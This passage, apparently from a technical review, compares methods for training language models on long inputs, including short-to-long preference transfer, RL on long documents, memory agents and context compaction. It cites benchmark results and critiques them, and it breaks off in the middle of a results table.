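On LongBench, DPO on short prompts achieved about 70% of the gain from DPO on long prompts (8.8 points out of 12.5), and on the 32K version of RULER about two-thirds. This supports the Qwen Team's view, though DPO on long prompts still did better. With a 14B model, the gap disappeared on LongBench, where both kinds of DPO scored 51.6, but not on RULER.

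The LongBench v2 results are harder to explain on that view. The benchmark has multiple-choice questions with four options, some about texts of more than 128,000 words, and short DPO lowered the model's score to roughly the level of guessing. This took at most about 78 updates, since training made a single pass through 5,000 pairs in batches of 64. Meta had suggested that short DPO was harmless to Llama 3 because it involved few updates, but here very few were enough to cause harm. Before DPO, however, Meta's model could already handle long texts well, while this one barely beat guessing. The algorithm also matters, because short training with ORPO left the score at 29.3.

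SoLoPO scored clearly higher than long DPO on LongBench v2 and at 32K, less than a point higher on LongBench, and lower at 4K. When training with DPO, SoLoPO's lower compute is therefore as good a reason to use it as its accuracy.

This evidence is limited because the "long" training contexts averaged only 7,500 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the short ones. The Qwen Team's preference pairs ran up to 8,192 tokens, so it could have used both sets in its short stage. The experiment shows that lengthening the training context from 1,100 to 7,500 tokens helps at 32,000 tokens, but it does not show whether going from 8,000 to 100,000 would help as much.

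Sun and colleagues also retrained LongPO on their own checked pairs. It scored 43.7 on LongBench, well above the untrained model but below ordinary long DPO. So unchecked answers can't be LongPO's only weakness, although they kept most of LongPO's default settings for the retraining, which may not have suited the new data.

### ProxyCoT: reason on the short version, then train on the full one

Li and colleagues carry over the reasoning behind an answer as well as the preference for it. Their method, ProxyCoT, first trains the model on short "proxy" contexts through RL with a verifiable reward, which takes little compute because each rollout is short. The model then writes out its reasoning for each proxy, and the researchers fine-tune it to reproduce that reasoning when given the full context. This second stage uses SFT, so it needs no long rollouts.

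Because the researchers scored the model after each stage, their results also test whether short RL carries over by itself. These are the percentages of SciTrek questions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered correctly:

| Training | Proxy context | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 30.8 |
| RL on full contexts | 66.1 | 32.9 |
| RL on proxies only | 91.5 | 29.0 |
| ProxyCoT (both stages) | 88.5 | 46.5 |

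RL on the proxies added 24 points on short inputs and nothing on long ones. Gemma3-4B showed much the same pattern. RL raised its proxy score from 34.2 to 88.5, but its full-context score only from 3.0 to 8.0. The second stage then raised the full-context score to 43.7.

This is the clearest evidence so far against relying on automatic carry-over, but SciTrek is an extreme case. Its proxies are lists that include the number of words in each title. A model trained on them learns to count, sort and compare, but gets no practice at finding an author's name in the text of an article. SoLoPO's short contexts were ordinary passages, which may be why more of its training carried over.

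The results don't favour direct training either. RL on full contexts added only 2 points, perhaps because a model that is usually wrong produces few good answers to reinforce. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, direct RL raised accuracy on full contexts from 44.5% to 48.1%, while ProxyCoT raised it to 52.7%.

Most of the value of the short RL stage, at least for Qwen, came from the examples it produced. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on reasoning generated by the RL-trained model, it scored 46.3, almost the same as when they continued from the RL-trained model. Gemma, however, scored 43.7 when it went through RL first and 37.3 when it didn't.

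### When no short passage is enough

All of these methods need a short text that contains everything relevant, but translation has no such text because every sentence of the source matters. The short and long inputs are therefore identical, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SoLoPO then reduces to ordinary preference training with no savings. Judging whether a novel's ending is earned, or whether a company's annual report is candid, raises the same difficulty because the evidence is the whole text.

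LongPO's results on RULER roughly illustrate this. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for retrieving facts at 128K rose from 26.9 to 88.2, while its score on aggregation tasks, which require counting words across the entire text, rose from 28.2 to 49.8. LongPO leaves aggregation out of its main averages on the grounds that language models find counting hard at any length. But before this training, the model scored 92.5 on these tasks at 4K, so length was a large part of the difficulty.

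Token-by-token grading of the kind that Zhang and colleagues use is also less reliable when evidence is scattered. *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026) compares two ways of ranking a model's answers: by how probable a larger model finds their tokens, and by how well they score on an automatic check of the finished task. On a task that required extracting data from several tables, the rankings disagreed on 40.6% of pairs when the input was under 8,000 tokens, and on 64.0% at 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, which is worse than chance. An answer that lists only three of five required items can still be made up of probable tokens. The larger model had read the full text in these tests, so they don't measure the passage-based method directly, but a grader that sees one passage would be even less likely to notice an omission elsewhere. Training on the larger model's token scores alone still raised a 4B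 model's average on five long-context benchmarks from 29.1 to 39.3, and correcting the scores with the automatic checks added only about one more point. However, most of the training prompts asked for retrieval or for answers grounded in specific evidence, where omissions matter less.

Even when a sufficient short text exists, someone has to find it. Li and colleagues repeated their short RL stage with different proxies for HotpotQA. The model reached 92.2% accuracy with evidence sentences that human annotators had marked, but only 35.1% with sentences that a search system had picked for their similarity to the question. Adding five irrelevant sentences for each relevant one did much less harm in a separate test of the full method (83.7%), so the main problem with automatic search is that it misses evidence.

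A proxy can also combine facts from many documents, so the approach applies more widely than LongPO's single-passage chunks suggest. SciTrek's questions compare all the articles in a collection, and a list of facts from every article is enough to answer them. Such a list is easy to compile when the facts already exist as structured data, as they did for SciTrek. After training on SciTrek, Qwen3-4B also improved from 24.9 to 42.5 out of 100 on questions about academic papers in Loong, a benchmark where every document in the prompt matters.

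Cases are harder when it is unclear what counts as relevant. Suppose a chunk of a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and an amendment 200 pages later changes it to 60. A model that has seen only the chunk might write the question "What is the notice period?" and answer "30 days". From the whole contract, it might correctly answer "60 days". LongPO would mark the first answer as preferred and teach the model to overlook the amendment. The LongPO researchers made such cases more likely by prompting the model for questions that connect ideas across the entire document, although it had seen only part of it. SoLoPO's experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the researchers lengthened their contexts with randomly chosen, unrelated documents, which would seldom contradict the passage.

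## The view that models must be trained on long inputs directly

The argument for running RL on long inputs is that finding scattered evidence, ignoring text that only looks relevant and combining the rest is a skill in itself, and a model can't practice it on a short prompt that contains only the relevant passage. Suppose developers give the model a whole contract, ask for the notice period and reward only the answer "60 days", which is the period set by an amendment. A model that stops at the first notice clause it finds scores zero, and it has to find the amendment to do better.

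In one of Wan and colleagues' tests of QwenLong-L1, the task was to use a company's financial filing, split into about 400 passages, to work out the cost of a $300 million note offering plus the first year's interest. Three neighbouring passages contain everything needed. Interest at 8% is $24 million, the discount was $7.5 million and the expenses were $0.9 million, so the answer is $32.4 million. The arithmetic is easy given only those passages. The original 14-billion-parameter model focused on a sentence about interest payments starting in October and got the first year's interest wrong. After SFT, the model kept going back over unrelated passages until it had used up its 10,000 tokens. After RL, it was distracted at first, but it checked its work, dropped the irrelevant details and got the answer right.

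That is one hand-picked example, but Wan and colleagues also counted how often the models recalled passages from the document, set subgoals, backtracked and verified their results. All four behaviours became more common during RL as scores rose. SFT made them more common too, but without a matching improvement in scores.

### Why RL on long inputs is unstable

In a preliminary experiment, Wan and colleagues compared RL on short-context tasks with RL on long-context ones. On long inputs, the reward rose more slowly and the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell further. The KL divergence, which tracks how far the policy has moved, also spiked occasionally.

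Low entropy slows learning. If the policy nearly always answers a question the same way, its eight rollouts will usually get the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Hard questions waste rollouts in a similar way. Assuming the rollouts are independent, a policy that is right half the time will produce eight equal scores in fewer than 1% of groups, while one that is right only 5% of the time will get all eight wrong in about 66% of groups.

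Wan and colleagues attribute the KL spikes to longer answers and widely varying input lengths, which make the updates less consistent. They had also removed the KL penalty to encourage exploration, so no term in the objective pulled the policy back after a jump.

### Three remedies in QwenLong-L1

Wan and colleagues started from 14B and 32B Qwen models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, mostly on short problems in maths, code and science. Their RL training set had 1,591 questions with known answers. About 600 required calculations from financial reports, and another 600 were multiple-choice questions that DeepSeek-R1 had written about legal, financial and other business documents. The rest required facts from several passages. The researchers trained on 32 A100 GPUs with eight rollouts per prompt and answers of up to 10,000 tokens.

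Training began with warm-up SFT on 5,305 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, with inputs of up to about 20,000 tokens. RL therefore started from a policy that could already find material in a document and state an answer clearly.

RL training then had two phases, the first with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens and the second with inputs between 20,000 and 60,000. The policy was therefore trained on the longest texts only after it had improved on shorter ones.

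The third remedy was to bring hard questions from the first phase back in the second. They defined a question's difficulty as one divided by the base model's average reward on it, so a question that the model answered correctly in one of eight attempts has a difficulty of 8. In practice, they kept the questions that the base model had never answered correctly. GRPO can learn from such a question only if the improved policy now sometimes succeeds. The returning questions earned lower rewards than the rest but kept the policy's entropy higher, which was the purpose of including them.

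The table gives average scores on seven document question-answering benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, discards groups of responses that all have the same score and loosens the clipping rule to slow the fall in entropy.

| Training | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Warm-up SFT | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| SFT, then DAPO | 68.3 | 70.7 |

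SFT supplied 3.2 points of the 32B model's headline 5.1-point gain, and RL supplied only about 2. RL did more for the 14B model, adding over 3 points. Six of the seven benchmarks had just 200 questions each, so chance alone could move an average by about a point. Two of them, DocMath and MuSiQue, also came from datasets that supplied training questions. But the 32B model's largest gain, 8.5 points, was on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers that wasn't a source of RL questions.

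Wan and colleagues tested warm-up SFT and phased RL separately, and each helped. RL in a single phase led to fluctuating KL divergence and entropy collapse. Phasing made less difference after warm-up SFT, which suggests that their effects partly overlap.

Wan and colleagues also replaced the warm-up with SFT on 10,000 long examples. This brought the 14B model to 67.1, but RL then added only 0.3 points, for a final score of 67.4. RL on the short SFT model added 3.2 points and reached 68.2. They conclude that too much imitation can leave a model with habits that RL can't improve. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the long SFT stage used almost twice as many examples and the RL after it ran in a single phase, which had performed worse in their other tests.

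The Qwen Team could instead conclude from the same result that skipping long RL loses very little after long SFT. Qwen2.5-Turbo had already been through SFT on examples of up to 262,144 tokens, and long RL then added only 0.3 points. These tests don't include a run of RL on short prompts alone, so they can't show how much of the RL gain needed long inputs.

### LoongRL and the hidden question

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on making the questions harder and kept the inputs to about 16,000 tokens. They considered RL at 128,000 tokens too demanding in computation and memory, and hoped that the habits learned at 16,000 would carry over to longer inputs.

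Their training data, called KeyChain, begins with questions that require facts from several short documents:

1. A 32B model attempts each of 277,000 questions eight times. The researchers discard those that it always or never answers correctly, which leaves 72,000.
2. They add unrelated documents until the text reaches about 16,000 tokens.
3. They remove the question from the prompt and hide it somewhere in the text. The prompt gives only a starting key, a random string of 32 characters.
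4. The text pairs that key with a second key, the second with a third, and so on until the last key leads to the question. Other chains lead to plausible questions that the model should not answer.

The model has to follow the correct chain to find the question, then answer it from the documents. No real user would hide a question like this, but a model can't solve the puzzle by skimming. During training, the models developed a routine of planning, retrieving evidence for each step, reasoning about it and rechecking anything doubtful.

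The full training mix had 7,500 KeyChain questions, 7,500 ordinary questions padded to similar lengths, 1,024 retrieval exercises and 5,000 short maths problems to preserve existing skills. RL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five question-answering benchmarks from 48.9 to 72.4, and the 14B version's from 53.1 to 74.2. Both models mostly kept their short-context skills, and the largest drop was 2.6 points, for the 14B model on an instruction-following test.

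When Wang and colleagues replaced the KeyChain questions with the same number of ordinary ones, the 7B model scored 66.2. Ordinary questions at the same length therefore account for about 17 points of its 23.5-point gain, and hiding the question added the other six.

Those gains come partly from testing on familiar material. Three of the five benchmarks come from the same datasets as the training questions, and the 7B model gained an average of 29 points on those three, compared with 16 on the other two. The starting models also weren't reasoning models. Their answers grew from about 200 to 1,400 tokens during RL, according to conference slides by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). RL on short problems can also teach a model to reason before it answers, but the ablations don't include a run on the short maths problems alone.

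Wang and colleagues also ran RULER, the set of artificial search and tracing tasks, on their own models and on QwenLong-L1. QwenLong-L1-32B started from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.3 | 89.5 | 81.8 | 69.4 |
| LoongRL-7B | 93.4 | 91.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 90.3 | 88.9 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| QwenLong-L1-32B | 87.6 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 70.2 |

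(The researchers behind OPSDL measured 25.1 at 128K for a Qwen2.5-7B model, so RULER scores from different studies aren't comparable.)

LoongRL's advantage over its starting model grew with input length, from about 1 point at 16K tokens to more than 7 at 128K, eight times the usual training length. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the training mix included retrieval exercises that imitated the RULER benchmark. The model still lost almost 17 points between 16K and 128K, so the habits it learned at 16K reduced the effect of length but did not remove it.

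The 32B rows are better evidence for training on long inputs. The starting model, trained mainly to reason about short problems, fell to 40.9 at 128K. QwenLong-L1 scored 29 points higher at that length, although none of its RL inputs was longer than 60,000 tokens. It also gained 9 points at 64K and lost only 2 to 3 points at 16K and 32K. The table doesn't separate the effects of RL and the warm-up SFT, but both used inputs much longer than a typical maths problem.

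### Training on inputs above 100,000 tokens

*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from the same Alibaba laboratory, describes RL on 14,100 questions, a larger set than QwenLong-L1 used. The inputs averaged 34,231 tokens, three times the average for QwenLong-L1, and the longest had 119,932. The laboratory started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and raised its average score on six long-context benchmarks by 9.9 points.

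Human annotators had struggled to write hard questions about texts of more than 32,000 tokens and to check the answers, so the laboratory generated the questions automatically. For one type of question, language models extracted facts from many documents and linked them in a graph. The laboratory then chose a path through facts in different documents and had a model write a question about it, sometimes with the names and dates disguised, so that a university might become "a prestigious science university in Beijing".

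The laboratory then filtered the questions in two ways. It dropped a question if a model could answer it without the documents, because such a question tests memory. It also added irrelevant documents and dropped the question if the model then never got it right. The second filter avoids wasting rollouts, but it also removes questions that the model always fails when the input is longer, which are the failures long-context RL is most needed to fix.

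The recipe uses its own methods to reduce instability. Each batch contains a balanced mix of task types, and the laboratory estimates advantages separately for each type so that differences in typical scores between tasks don't bias the updates. A new algorithm, Adaptive Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization, uses the policy's entropy to regulate how strongly below-average answers push the policy away from what it wrote. The laboratory updates the policy only once per batch, so the policy never trains on rollouts from an older version of itself. As with QwenLong-L1, input lengths increase during training.

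The 9.9-point gain can't be attributed to longer inputs alone, because the laboratory had also changed the starting model, the questions and the algorithm since QwenLong-L1. However, the new starting model could already reason at length, so the gain is harder to explain as the model learning to think before it answers. Scores also improved on long dialogues, tool use and science questions, which suggests that the training taught more than the format of the benchmarks.

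### Long-MDR: lengthening an agent's task in stages

An agent's context grows as it works, so researchers can train on longer contexts by allowing more steps. Tai, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Long-MDR* (October 2026) with a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and examining images. They capped the context at 128,000 tokens and eventually allowed 75 rounds of tool use, which they describe as a first for online RL on agents of this kind.

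They had already fine-tuned the agent on about 27,000 demonstrations, but a conventional RL set-up still worked badly at this scale. At first the agent was too weak to use its large budget, so it produced long, compute-heavy rollouts and learned little from them. Later its entropy collapsed while it still had room to improve. Low entropy may harm an agent more than a model answering a single question, because the agent's early searches determine much of what it sees afterwards.

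Tai and colleagues made three changes. For the first five training steps, a 27-billion-parameter teacher model rated each token the agent wrote. With $r$ as the rollout's reward, $\pi_T$ as the teacher and $\pi$ as the agent, the extra advantage for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big((1-r)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)},\,-2,\,2\Big)$$

where both probabilities depend on everything that came before the token. If a rollout earned 0.2 and the teacher was twice as likely as the agent to write a particular token, that token gets +0.55. The clipping keeps any single token from having an outsized effect, and rollouts with fully correct answers get no correction from the teacher. The agent therefore receives detailed feedback at the stage when its final scores say little about what went wrong.

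The second change was to raise the limit on tool use from 25 rounds to 50 after five steps, and to 75 after fifteen. The third was for runs where entropy fell sharply while the answer scores stayed flat. The researchers would return to a checkpoint from before the fall and continue with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. They did this once, returning to step 20 of a run that ended at step 25.

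The evidence for these changes is suggestive. An agent allowed 75 rounds from the start did no better early on than one limited to 25, and then got worse. But it was still learning from the teacher as it declined, and a 25-round agent that kept its teacher for ten steps declined too. Prolonged teaching could therefore explain the decline just as well as the larger budget could. The rescue has a similar problem, because the agent's subsequent score of 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of browsing with images, came from a check that allowed 75 rounds. The agent scored 35.7% in the main evaluation, which allowed 50 rounds and blocked websites that might contain the answers.

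The advantage over a good agent trained on demonstrations was also small. DeepVoyager-VL, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained without RL, scored between 0.4 and 3.4 points lower on the six benchmarks that Tai and colleagues report. The two agents started from different models, so the gap doesn't measure what RL added, but it is consistent with the modest gains from RL in QwenLong-L1.

The 75-round figure is also a maximum. The average number of tool calls was much lower, rising from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five. Wrong answers took more calls on average than right ones at every step, so many of the longest rollouts were probably failed searches.

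### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclose

By 2026 several developers offered models that accept a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks. It then trained a single model to match more than ten of these specialists on text the single model had written.

DeepSeek used different context windows in RL for the models' three reasoning modes, with longer windows and weaker length penalties for the most intensive one. Its account of post-training doesn't give the sizes of these windows. It does describe software for running RL on million-token sequences, including a service that resumes an interrupted rollout where it stopped. So DeepSeek could evidently run RL at that length, but it doesn't report how many rollouts, if any, came near it. The report lists windows of 8K, 128K and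 384K for the three modes, but only for benchmark tests. On one retrieval test, accuracy was stable up to 128K tokens and declined beyond that. Without knowing the RL lengths, outsiders can't tell whether longer RL would have prevented the decline.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which also has a million-token window, in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* (Laurent, 2026) quotes Moonshot's technical report on the earlier stages of training, where the window grew from 8K to 64K tokens and later from 256K to 1 million. For RL, the arxiviq newsletter's summary of the report, *Kimi K3*, describes Moonshot as scaling agent training "across a 1-million-token context window". If that is accurate, Moonshot has gone well beyond the limits in the other work discussed here, including the 258,048 tokens that NVIDIA allowed for Nemotron 3.5 Super. But the window is an upper limit, as Long-MDR's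 75 rounds were, and most tasks may use only a fraction of it. The summary doesn't give a typical rollout length.

### Direct training also relies on transfer

The lengths that researchers have published are often modest:

| Work | Average in RL | Limit in RL | Limit in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 11,437 tokens | 60K tokens | 120K tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | about 16K tokens, apart from the short maths problems | about 21K tokens | 128K tokens |
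| *QwenLong-L1.5* | 34,231 tokens | 119,932 tokens | 4 million tokens, read in chunks |
| Tai and colleagues | 14 to 22 tool calls | 75 rounds, 128K tokens | 50 rounds in the main tests |

The Qwen Team trained on preference pairs of up to 8,192 tokens and relied on the results carrying over to longer prompts. Wang and colleagues also relied on this transfer, training at twice that length, which would still have counted as short in the Qwen Team's SFT stage. Much of the evidence for training on long inputs is therefore also evidence for short-to-long transfer. The two views differ more about what the training prompts must contain for transfer to happen than about whether it happens.

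The results so far suggest that training prompts need to make the model search for evidence. Li and colleagues' short proxies for SciTrek removed that search, and RL on them did not improve accuracy on the full articles. KeyChain prompts are also far shorter than the longest tests, but they require the model to find the evidence among irrelevant documents, and the benefit persisted at 128K. This explanation is plausible, but the models and tasks differed, so the comparison is not controlled.

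Training on long inputs doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will learn. Li and colleagues' RL on SciTrek's full articles achieved little, perhaps because the model was usually wrong at the start. The warm-up stages, easier first phases and filtered questions described above are meant to ensure that the model succeeds often enough to learn.

If the search is what matters, inputs of 16,000 to 20,000 tokens might be enough for many tasks and would use a small fraction of the compute that full-length rollouts need. Longer inputs would still be necessary for skills that a 16,000-token text can't exercise, such as keeping count of hundreds of items or noticing that a late chapter contradicts an early one. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model at 16,000 tokens and another at 128,000 with the same total compute, and comparing them on both kinds of task.

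Such a test would settle the question only for accuracy. The four recipes in the table mainly reward correct answers, whereas the Qwen Team's claim was about human preferences. A model could need long inputs to learn to find an amendment on page 200 of a contract, yet still learn from short inputs to admit when the contract gives no date.

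## The view that long tasks should be split into short ones

Developers can also split up the work so that the model never processes the whole text at once. It can read a document one passage at a time and keep notes, or stop partway through a long job, summarise what it has done and continue from the summary. If no step is longer than 8,000 tokens, RL on steps up to that length covers every prompt length the model will receive in use. The computation needed for attention also grows in proportion to the document's length, not its square.

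Splitting may also help with scoring, because a person or a reward model can judge a short step without reading everything else. OpenAI built a book-summarising system around this advantage in 2021. But most later systems split only the reading and score just the final result, so they still need a reliable way to score the whole task.

### Summarising books from the bottom up

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of how to align models on tasks whose results are hard or slow for people to evaluate. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. The model, a version of GPT-3, couldn't read a whole novel in a single pass, because its context window was 2,048 tokens and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

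In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a program cuts a book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarises each one. The model then summarises those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the results in groups of up to eight, until one summary remains. A 100,000-word novel would give roughly 220 passages, then 20 summaries, then three, then one. The model also sees earlier summaries from the same level, which give it some idea of the story so far.

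Contractors compared pairs of summaries of the same input, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. The contractors had to consider only that step's input, which was either a passage or a handful of summaries. Having them read the whole book first would have been more than 50 times as expensive per data point. During RL, each summary was a complete episode with its own score, and no reward passed from one step to another. All the training therefore used short prompts, and it was always clear which step a score belonged to.

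However, a contractor who sees only the input can't tell when the input is wrong, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary earns a good score. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Later steps could repeat the error or leave it out, but they couldn't correct it without the original text. Omissions also build up. If each of four levels keeps a particular fact 90% of the time, the final summary includes it only 66% of the time.

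Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books published in 2020. Contractors who had read the books gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries, and some human-written summaries received the same score. On average, the model's book summaries were much worse than people's and often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than the model's work on any individual step, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

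RL on the higher levels was difficult. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first step that combined them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every level. So the method also relied on transfer from a few early steps to the full process. The steps were all similar tasks, which probably helped.

### A memory rewritten after every passage

Answering a question is easier to split than summarising a novel, because the model knows from the start what to look for. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a window of about 8,000 tokens, which held the question, a 5,000-token passage, a 1,024-token memory and the model's output. After each passage, the model overwrites the memory with a new version in ordinary text. At the end of the document, it answers from the question and the memory alone. In the earlier contract example, the model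 could record a notice period of 30 days, then change it to 60 when it reached the amendment.

The researchers used RL to train the models on documents of about 60,000 tokens, which take 12 memory updates. They then tested the models on documents of up to 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 updates. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs were mixed with irrelevant ones. The last two models read the whole document directly.

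| Model | 7K | 112K | 448K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7B | 81.3 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| MemAgent, 14B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| QwenLong-L1-32B | 72.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 11.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 60.2 | 50.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 | – |

MemAgent lost only about 9 points as the documents became 500 times longer. Without RL, the same procedure beat direct reading, but its scores still fell substantially with length, so the models evidently had to learn what to keep. Qwen2.5-1M accepts a million tokens but got nothing right at 896,000, which also casts some doubt on the view that short-prompt RL is enough.

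Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, objects that Yu and colleagues tested MemAgent mainly on the kind of question they had trained it on, and compared it only with other small models. On more varied questions from LongBench, the 14B version improved from 42.0 to 51.0, which put it about level with QwenLong-L1-32B, which scored 50.7 by reading the documents directly. These documents were much shorter than the ones in the table, so there was less to gain from splitting them.

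Overwriting the memory also risks discarding a fact before the model reaches the text that makes it relevant. *PI-Mem* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by hiding four values in a long text and checking how many were in the final memory. At 1 million tokens, a MemAgent version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B kept 58.6% of them.

PI-Mem, their alternative, reads all the passages in parallel:

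1. The model reads each passage separately, alongside the question and the same shared memory, and reports whether the passage adds useful evidence.
2. The system discards the passages that add nothing, and the model merges the remaining evidence into a new memory.
3. The model reads every passage again with the new memory, so a name found in one passage can reveal the importance of another.
4. The process stops when no passage adds anything, or after three rounds, and the model answers from the memory.

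PI-Mem kept all four values in every case at 1 million tokens. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on inputs of about 28,000 tokens and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on inputs of about 140,000, with a small bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. At 3.6 million tokens, the Qwen3.5 version answered 76.6% of questions correctly and MemAgent answered 70.3%, a difference of only four questions out of 64. The averages over ten lengths, with 64 questions at each, are firmer evidence, at 81.3% for PI-Mem and 76.6% for MemAgent. At 3.6 million tokens, PI-Mem also took about a sixth as long as MemAgent because it didn't have to process the passages in order.

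Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that splitting is less necessary for newer models. On RULER tasks that differed from the training questions, the original Qwen3.5 model scored 95.8 at 512,000 tokens by reading the text directly, while the MemAgent version scored 86.4. MemAgent scored higher only at 1 million tokens, by 83.9 to 75.6. PI-Mem did better than direct reading at every length, but its lead was at most 2.3 points up to 512,000 tokens. The case for splitting is therefore strongest when a text is longer than the model can read reliably, and that limit has been rising.

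### CompactionRL: training an agent to summarise its own work

A programming agent may fill its context window with files, test results and error messages before it finds a bug. Many systems handle this by compaction, in which the agent summarises its history when the window is nearly full and continues from the summary. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) made these summaries part of RL training.

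The quality of the summaries affects how many problems an agent solves. In one experiment, GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, worked on software problems, and only the model that wrote its summaries varied. It solved 49.0% of the problems with the weakest summariser and 55.5% with the strongest. If a summary leaves out a file path or a failed command, even a capable agent can repeat earlier work or take the wrong approach.

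For the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the window is 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the agent writes a summary of the goal, completed steps, unresolved errors and likely next steps. It then continues with the original instructions, the summary and the last two exchanges with its tools. It can do this up to three times, so one attempt can take up to 320,000 tokens without any step exceeding 80,000. RL trains both the actions and the summaries using a final reward that depends on whether the agent completed the task.

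The table gives the percentage of tasks that GLM-4.5-Air completed, averaged over three runs. The researchers had already fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from a stronger model. They used a random 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software issues to fix. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
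| No RL | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| RL without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| RL with compaction, summaries untrained | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |

All four versions could use compaction during the test. CompactionRL raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 6.6 points in total, but ordinary RL accounted for 2.7 of these, and training the summaries added only the last 1.9, or about four tasks out of 200. The standard deviation between runs of the same model was as high as 2.4 points, so this 1.9-point gain is uncertain. The benefit was clearer on Terminal-Bench, where training the summaries added 4.5 points for this model and 7.8 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

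CompactionRL also beat RL with an undivided 160,000-token window, which scored 64.0 on SWE-bench Verified. But the CompactionRL agent had up to twice as many tokens in total, which may explain some of its lead. The same agent scored only 61.8 when tested in an undivided window of the same size. So an agent trained to work from summaries doesn't necessarily become better at using a long history, and developers who want both abilities may have to train for each.

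Z.ai used CompactionRL in training its GLM-5.2 model, which has about 750 billion parameters. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 accepts a million tokens, up from 200,000 for GLM-5. Z.ai evidently didn't consider the larger window a substitute for compaction. Sandlund reports that OpenAI and the code editor company Cursor have also described training their coding models to compact their histories.

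### Finding the summary that lost the vital fact

Suppose an agent writes three summaries during a task, the first omits an error message, and the final patch fails. The reward is zero, but that doesn't show which summary caused the failure. MemAgent compares rollouts as GRPO does and gives every memory update in a rollout the same advantage, so an update that preserved a vital fact gets the same correction as a later one that deleted it. These errors should average out over enough rollouts, but long rollouts take the most compute to repeat.

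CompactionRL deals with part of this by returning to PPO. In principle, the value network's prediction should fall when a bad summary makes success less likely. The window also limits how much the value network has to read at once. A further correction reduces the credit for earlier segments. If $A$ is a token's advantage calculated within its own segment and $N$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in later segments, the corrected advantage is

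$$\hat A=(\gamma\lambda)^{N}A$$

where $\gamma\lambda$ is a number just below 1. At 0.9999, for instance, 10,000 later tokens reduce the advantage to 37% of its original size. Without the correction, PPO would treat the final result as if it came right after each summary, and the SWE-bench Verified score fell from 66.4 to 63.0. A version based on GRPO reached only 61.8. The correction depends on distance alone, however, so it reduces the credit for a good early summary just as much as for a bad one.

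In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) give each summary its own score. They reason that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. After the agent has continued from a summary, the same model recomputes the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote, this time given the original history. If the tokens are about as probable with the history as with the summary, the summary probably kept what mattered. The summary's reward is the negative of the total KL divergence between the model's predictions in the two cases, up to the next compaction or the end of the task.

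The comparison also provides feedback on each token $a$ that the agent writes after the summary:

$$A=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid\text{full history})}{\pi(a\mid\text{summary})}$$

Both probabilities are also conditioned on everything the agent has written since the summary. Suppose the agent reruns a test because the summary didn't mention that it had already failed. If the model would be only a twentieth as likely to write that command given the full history, the token gets −3.0. RECAP adds these signals to the usual advantage from the final reward. Neither signal requires extra rollouts, because the agent has already written the text.

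OPSDL, described earlier, reverses this comparison, using the short passage as the guide and treating the long document as the source of error. RECAP assumes the model behaves better with the full history. This assumption is reasonable here because the histories fit in a 32,000-token window, but it would be less safe at lengths the model handles badly.

Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with up to three compactions. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent answers research questions by searching a fixed collection of documents.

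| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 |
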